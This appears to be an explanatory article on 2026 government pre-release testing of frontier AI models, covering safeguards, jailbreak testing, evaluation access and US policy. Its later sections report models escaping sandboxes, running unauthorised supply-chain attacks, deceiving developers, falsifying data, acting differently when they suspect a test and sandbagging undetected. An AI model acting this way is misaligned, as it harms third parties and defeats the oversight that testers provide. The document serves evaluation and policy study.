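# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and what restricted access shows about cyber and biological risk

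## Frontier models, misuse risk and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Governments now test some of these models before the public can use them, and developers sometimes release their most capable model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to selected users. Both practices stem from the worry that a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software, or help a laboratory redesign a virus, could do the same for a criminal.

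On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released one model as two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and, in collaboration with the US government, limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and charged the same price for both. When a Fable user asks for help breaking into a network, the answer comes from Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, while a Mythos user gets the full model's answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had held less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind. Anthropic kept the arrangement on 9 November, when it again offered one model under two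 names in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Why one model serves both defence and attack

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the ranking changes within weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results from a test in which models try to rediscover known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September only to vetted organisations, found 78.3% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, released to ordinary customers the same month, found 81.3% after Anthropic switched off the model's safeguards. Without its safeguards, a public model can therefore have as much dangerous ability as a restricted one.

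The test also shows why the ability to defend software is hard to separate from the ability to attack it. A vulnerability is a flaw in code that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw before fixing it, and often writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. An attacker takes the same two steps and then uses the exploit on somebody else's system. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent the year doing the defender's work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) carried a statement from a Mozilla engineer that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery results, although earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The same skill can be used on other software, including by attackers.

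Biology has the same problem, which specialists call dual use. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect how the virus's outer shell assembles, and it outperformed specialised protein models although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The company pointed out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It also said that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that the model could design a working pathogen.

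### Uplift

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what any search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task with a search engine and 5 of them complete it. Another 100 people, similar in skill, attempt it with a model and 10 complete it. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of two. Both figures are correct, but only the first can tell a government how many more successes to expect. If *N* people try, *p*₀ is their chance of success without the model and *p*₁ their chance with it, then

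extra successes = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The factor by which a model raises the chance of success is misleading on its own when the base rate is tiny. If 10,000 people try and a model doubles their chance of success from 5% to 10%, the expected number of successes rises by 500. If the model instead doubles a chance of one in a million, the expected rise is 0.01, so there would almost certainly be no extra successes.

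A small difference in percentage points can also mislead. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet it means about ten extra successes among the 10,000. How much those ten matter depends on the task, since ten more engineered epidemics would be a catastrophe and ten more defaced websites only a nuisance.

Very low base rates also make the factor hard to measure. If one person in a thousand can complete a task unaided, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in a comparison group of 100 will succeed, and the factor then can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. This is one reason evaluators often measure a single step, like the virus-shell prediction above, and then argue about how much that step contributes to the whole task.

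### Capability, safeguards, remaining risk and conduct

People who call a model dangerous may mean any of four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

To measure a model's full capability, testers run it with the safeguards off. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government team, tested three OpenAI models against a simulated company network whose designers had planted no route of attack. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, and it treats the result as a minimum for what the models can do. It also warns that the figures do not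 reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on.

Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing a capable model. Developers monitor traffic, check users' identities, run classifiers and train models to refuse some requests. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers on Fable 5 stopped it from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, which makes it more valuable to an attacker. An external bug bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, though British government testers made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

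Classifiers can also block harmless work. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Help Net Security reported that by November, Fable 5.2 was producing about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before, but the drop in blocks cannot confirm this, since a weaker classifier would also block less.

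Remaining risk is the risk left once safeguards are in place. It depends on the model's capability, how well the safeguards hold, how many people can reach the model, how many of them mean harm and how much damage one success would do. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic added after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on both models. The classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". If the figure were exactly 99% and each try were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real tries are not independent, and a hundred in a row ought to attract attention. Anthropic's stated aim is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Restricted access removes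 the safeguards but reduces the number of people who can reach the model. No test measures the total remaining risk directly, so which arrangement leaves less is a matter of judgement.

Separately from misuse, a model may act without permission even when its user has asked for nothing wrong. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. The models became better at finding vulnerabilities over the same releases, so greater capability need not bring worse conduct. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour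 outside tests harder to predict.

A developer may withhold a model because of how it behaves, even if the risk of misuse has not changed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was dissatisfied with how well the model was "staying within scope and authorization". Vetting customers does little to prevent this kind of fault, since it can occur even when the user is honest.

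### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what outsiders know about these four matters comes from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on dangerous abilities. It lists the abilities the developer will watch for, sets capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for specified safeguards or limits on release) and commits the developer to a response when a model reaches one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

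A system card is the developer's report on a particular model, usually published on release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on training, the company's internal use of the model, biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. The framework sets the risk thresholds, and the card records which of them the model meets. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's central finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A card can also contain unwelcome results. In this one, OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance and said it had adjusted the model's refusals in response. Still, the developer writes both documents and chooses what to publish, so the main check on them is an outside tester with access to the model.

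### The public bodies

The US government's civilian testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and had completed more than 40 assessments by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on. By autumn it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP, on condition of anonymity,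 that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A model's ability to attack computer systems and its ability to defend them are therefore both relevant to the agency's work. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, has a secret budget, and answers to the defence secretary and, on intelligence matters, to the Director of National Intelligence.

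Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran the network test described above, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. Associated Press reports that CAISI has about one-eighth of UK AISI's funding, which implies that UK AISI receives roughly $80 million a year. Unlike CAISI, UK AISI was still publishing detailed results in December 2026.

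The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. It is a regulator as well as a technical body, because it supervises how companies offering general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

### The models of 2026

Release scope means who may use a model and which abilities each group may use. It can change soon after launch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited a new model on 26 June at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, it reports, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. The OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and wider access would follow, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). Google gave Gemini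 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts first and then opened it to paying subscribers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

Other releases kept giving different users different access. TechSpot describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as another pair built on one model, with one public and the other restricted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, a month after a pause that *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes to the company's safety protocols. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained specifically for security work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the short customer list to fear that the model could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

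| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Release scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | Selected cyber defenders and software providers |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | First half of the year | Public |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Public; suspended in June, back by 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Selected partners; suspended in June, then restored to some US organisations |
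| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June | About 20 government-approved partners at first |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September | Fable public; Mythos for approved organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | Public |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September | Public; advanced cyber abilities by application |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Held back in September | No public release |
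| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 5 November | A small number of approved customers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | November | Selected cyber experts, then paying subscribers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Fable public; Mythos for vetted organisations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Public |

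## What pre-deployment access consists of

Pre-deployment access is the access a developer gives a tester to a model before releasing it to customers. When the tester is a public body such as CAISI or UK AISI, the government can examine the model and tell the developer what it finds, but it can't stop the release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 while UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, according to its list of publications.

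Under a voluntary agreement, a government can examine a model only as long as the developer consents. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That goodwill came under strain in the autumn, when there were reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the Trump administration had dropped its request that developers not share models with the institute before release.

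Government testers get early access to a model to find out what a malicious user could do with it, and they may receive a version that the developer will never sell. This differs from procurement, in which a government buys a model for its own staff and wants to know whether it does the job.

Private evaluators sometimes get early access too. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the security company had the same model attack current commercial software and hardware. A private evaluator under contract tests what its agreement with the developer covers. A public body also informs its own government and can draw on official expertise. For example, evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding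 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Access also differs from a licence, which is legal permission the developer would need before selling the model. NIST says CAISI's agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so the company still decides whether to release the model.

### Timing, length and the version tested

A developer can give access while it is still training a model, shortly before release, or both. During training, the tester gets a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one stage of training. The developer then has time to fix whatever the tester finds, but later training may change the model enough to make the results out of date. A test of the final version applies directly to what customers will use, but it comes when delaying the release is expensive.

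In December 2026, after UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. That difference matters for what a customer could do with the model, but it matters less for the finding about capability, because UK AISI had deliberately tested the model with its safeguards off.

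The length of access varies from days to months. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5's release that August, and the arrangement continued afterwards. A team with three days can run tests it has already prepared, while a team with months can find a weakness, wait for the developer to fix it, and try again.

A short access window limits testing more when tasks are slow. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on UK AISI's simulated network took 42.6 hours. A team with three days could run many copies at once, but if it discovered a set-up mistake only after a typical run had finished, it would have no time for another. The same network had such a mistake, a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than UK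 AISI had intended.

### What the tester can see and change

The most basic form is query access, in which the tester sends requests and reads the answers as a customer would. The tester can see how the model responds, but often can't tell why it responds that way.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It helps testers tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one and look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo saw GPT-6 Astra's traces on two of its three days with the model. It had no access to the traces of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

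Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples the tester chooses. Testers use it to learn whether a determined user could train a safeguard away, which they can't find out by sending the model questions. UK AISI has studied this in open-weight protein models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and UK AISI found the filtering effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

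A tester who has the weights can fine-tune the model and study its internal calculations without relying on what the model writes about itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have each listed what they gave government testers in 2025, and neither list includes weights or fine-tuning access.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the testers' questions. This is a problem when a question draws on secret intelligence, for example about a foreign weapons programme. NIST says CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. Officials there could check whether a model supplies a missing step that they know about but the developer does not.

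The right to publish affects only who learns what a tester finds. UK AISI published its own account of GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had summarised the early results in the system card, so readers can compare the two. By May 2026 CAISI had also evaluated some models that were still unreleased. An unreleased model usually has no system card, so if CAISI doesn't publish its findings, only the developer and the government will see them.

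### Safeguards off and safeguards on

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with 100 harmful tasks and gets usable help with two. The model could be a strong one that can do 80 of the tasks but has safeguards that block 78 of them, or a weak one that has no safeguards and can do only two. On the day of the test, customers would get the same amount of harmful help from either. If someone found a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard, the strong model would help with 80 tasks and the weak model still with two.

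Testers measure capability with the safeguards off because otherwise they can't tell whether a model refused or was unable to answer. Developers often supply a "helpful-only" model, a variant without the usual refusals. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed.

Testers can't use a helpful-only model to measure how well the safeguards work, because it doesn't have them. They need the version customers will get, with the same refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans, configured the same way. Configuration matters because a good classifier is useless on any route that bypasses it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI found several gaps of this kind when it tested OpenAI's products from end to end.

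Testers may also want only some of the safeguards switched off. OpenAI disabled its account bans for UK AISI, so the testers could continue after a real attacker would have been banned. They found more vulnerabilities this way, including some that OpenAI thinks an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. By the end of the work, anyone developing a universal jailbreak against the full system would have triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that such a person would probably have been caught and banned. This is plausible, but the test couldn't confirm it with the bans off, and an attacker who spread the work over many accounts might have lasted longer.

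### What testers found in 2025

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to it, learned how it was built, and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

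CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a way of misleading the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it. A team with less time might have stopped at its first conclusion. The case also supports continuing to test after release, since CAISI used its early access mainly to understand the product and found the flaws later.

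UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers.

Both institutes also tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the tests found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses directly. One universal jailbreak exposed a class of weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic was still using another, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its safeguards when it published its account. The account gives no repair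 times.

The two companies wrote these accounts themselves, on the same day in September 2025, and had a strong incentive to choose examples that ended in a fix. NIST has since credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both companies, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. The reported fixes are believable, but the accounts are poor evidence of how many weaknesses remained.

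### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI examined whether the model would attack something nobody had asked it to attack. The institute based the test on recent cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker harms people by corrupting software they rely on and trust.

UK AISI tested the model with the cyber classifiers off. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so nothing the model did could reach a real network.

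GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and put harmful code into simulated open-source projects. The two older models never asked for permission. Astra often did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

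OpenAI's system card gave earlier figures from the same line of work. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The later 29.2% probably comes from a different version of the test, since the institute was still experimenting when the card was published, so the two reports do not show that the model got worse.

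OpenAI's own testing had suggested the opposite. OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks and planted an unauthorised target nearby that they could attack in order to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, but warned that a zero on this test did not show that it would respect every boundary. UK AISI then found a boundary that Astra crossed more often than Sol did. Without outside access, the public record would have contained only OpenAI's comparison, which favoured Astra.

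According to UK AISI, the main weakness of its result is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies its environment as simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, in real incidents, other developers' models have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting. A model that makes this mistake can do real damage while acting as if it were in a test. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, and UK AISI adds that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary.

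### Rare failures and short tests

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 1,000 runs on average. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one run and *n* is the number of independent runs, then

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, a tester who does 300 runs (*n* = 300) has about a 74% chance of missing the failure. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 3,000 runs. If customers later run the model a million times under similar conditions, they can expect about 1,000 failures.

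When Apollo ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times, the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. A team that stopped at 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo could do 10,000 runs even within a three-day window, but that many runs would be impractical for longer tasks. The runs in which GPT-6 Astra broke into UK AISI's simulated network had a median cost of $429, and 3,000 runs at that cost would total about $1.3 million.

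Running the same scenario more times doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the failure rate depends heavily on the scenario. In the earlier supply-chain figures, changing the instructions reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%. A tester who tried only the stricter wording could do thousands of runs and still misjudge how the model behaves when its instructions are vague. Testers usually improve their scenarios by learning from past incidents, as UK AISI did here, but the institute says that finding new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question".

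### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators also learn less from a large number of runs if the model can tell it is being tested. They call this evaluation awareness. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra expressed it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. These rates count only samples in which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

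A model's awareness that it may be in a test can distort the result in either direction. It may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it assumes that nothing around it is real. Testers who have the reasoning traces can exclude the runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, then check whether the result holds. OpenAI did this after replaying more than 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Among tasks where neither model wrote of any suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

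Testers can also try to make the test more realistic, but this is difficult for a government body whose equipment is recognisable. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

### How deep access should go

OpenAI and Anthropic both say deeper access worked. Anthropic found that it helped government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and OpenAI found that continuing work can yield more than a single test before release. Both companies described arrangements they had chosen and could end. It is harder to decide how much access a tester should get when the developer would rather give less, since each increase in access has drawbacks for the company.

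Pre-deployment access can also require a developer to share secrets. Anthropic gave the testers details of its safeguard design and a record of known vulnerabilities, which would help an attacker and probably a competitor. Anthropic says this information let testers focus on the most likely weak points instead of searching blindly. That is a good reason to share it with a small, trusted team, but a weaker one as the number of evaluators grows.

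Theft is a more serious concern with weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. OpenAI encrypts its Astra checkpoints and restricts who can access them, and a copy on a government computer would need equally strong protection. But much of what testers want doesn't require a copy, because a developer can supply reasoning traces and classifier scores from its own servers, and could run fine-tuning there on a tester's behalf.

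Studying a model's internals requires more access, and the case for it has become stronger. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. Astra could also underperform on a test when told to, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. Outside testers who have only answers and traces will find such methods difficult to use.

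Testing models with safeguards off also creates risks. In 2026 UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later said it would review its procedures for third-party testing.

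A developer could reasonably want better containment before handing over another unprotected model. Keeping such tests in-house would be harder to justify, because the companies' own tests failed in similar ways the same year. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations. In October, UK AISI described security changes to its test environment and said there was more to do.

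Deep access also takes up staff time. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI in 2025 and met its team about once a week, while Anthropic kept daily contact with the testers during critical phases. Few companies could do this for every evaluator and every release. A lasting arrangement reduces the work, because testers who already know a system need less explanation for the next version. A brief test takes even less staff time, but it may provide little evidence. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the short testing window and how often the model recognised the tests.

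## Access by voluntary agreement in the United States and Britain

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding. If a developer stopped sending models, the government could object but could not use the memorandum to get them.

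Both sides have reasons to agree. The government learns what a model can do before criminals or foreign states can try it. The developer gets testing from people who may know about threats its own staff don't, and it can tell customers and legislators that officials have examined its product.

### The American agreements

NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. NIST did not explain what made a model major or how long testers would have with it. The institute also planned to collaborate closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback on safety.

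NIST said the agreements built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on promises leading developers had made to his administration. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon afterwards, and CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* called the new administration's plans for the institute unclear.

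The agreements survived because they depended on the companies' consent, not on the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main job largely unchanged, including the voluntary agreements. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Commerce Department told CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, a detail that became important a year later.

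On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not list the changes. Officials from other agencies could comment on CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

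In the same announcement, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but these may not all have been done before release. Just before giving the figure, NIST mentioned both tests of unreleased models and assessments of released ones. CAISI also has instructions to assess foreign systems, which it would rarely be able to obtain early. The figure doesn't show how often CAISI evaluated a model before release or how often a developer changed something as a result.

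The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results and did not include every frontier developer. The May agreements added developers, but still not all of them. Meta, for example, appears in neither of NIST's announcements.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

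On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers several aspects of computer security, and Section 3 deals with access to models. That section gave three departments 60 days to set up a way of testing models and a framework for developers who wanted to take part. The three were the Treasury, the defence department acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security department acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

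The agencies' first task was to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies would use this process to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number or description of that level.

Read literally, the order gives the NSA director the power to set the threshold, and the power to designate individual models seems to follow from it. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Nobody from the Commerce Department is on that list. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how officials judged its model.

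The second task was to design the voluntary framework. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive the model early, mostly for defence.

Those 30 days precede the model's release to the developer's partners, not its public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and to sell it to everyone on 1 December. The government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest, which is 30 days before the banks get the model and 91 days before the public does. If the developer never sells the model publicly, the government still gets its time before the banks. If the developer releases the model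 to the public without giving it to partners first, the order sets no period. The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so two days would satisfy the text. An earlier draft had 90 days.

The order also leaves unclear whether the 30 days include the initial testing needed to determine that a model is covered. In practice, a developer could give the government much longer by coming forward early, or leave it little time after the designation by coming forward late.

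Access comes with conditions to protect the developer. The order requires the framework to include suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, untrustworthy insiders, intellectual property, use of the model and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. A strict rule on use might let the NSA test a model but not use it in its own operations.

Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together, so officials have a say in who gets the model first even though they have no power to approve its release.

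Section 3 ends with a clause saying that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and later in June the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that believed officials had leaked its secrets would have to sue under some other law or contract.

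The scheme covers only cyber ability. A model that could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The American government still relied on CAISI's agreements for biology.

### The August framework and the NSA

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said the agencies had finished the framework on time and that talks about next steps were under way. Three days after that article, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential. On 10 September the White House still had not released the framework, according to CBS News.

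It does not appear to have done so by early December either. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met six companies to discuss a different document, the voluntary accord they had signed with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The article does not mention the August framework.

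The accord cannot replace government testing, because the company hires the auditor and the controls are meant to stop models from acting without permission. The August framework deals instead with how much a model could help an attacker.

The framework's membership is also secret. In late August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has joined, or whether a model that went on sale in the autumn had been through the process.

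The NSA wants access to "all" models, while Section 3 provides for access only to covered ones. A sensible reason for wanting broader access is that an agency that waited for developers to identify their own dangerous models would miss some. A threshold can only identify models that somebody has measured, and a developer may not realise how capable its model is. Even UK AISI, which specialises in testing these models, underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra.

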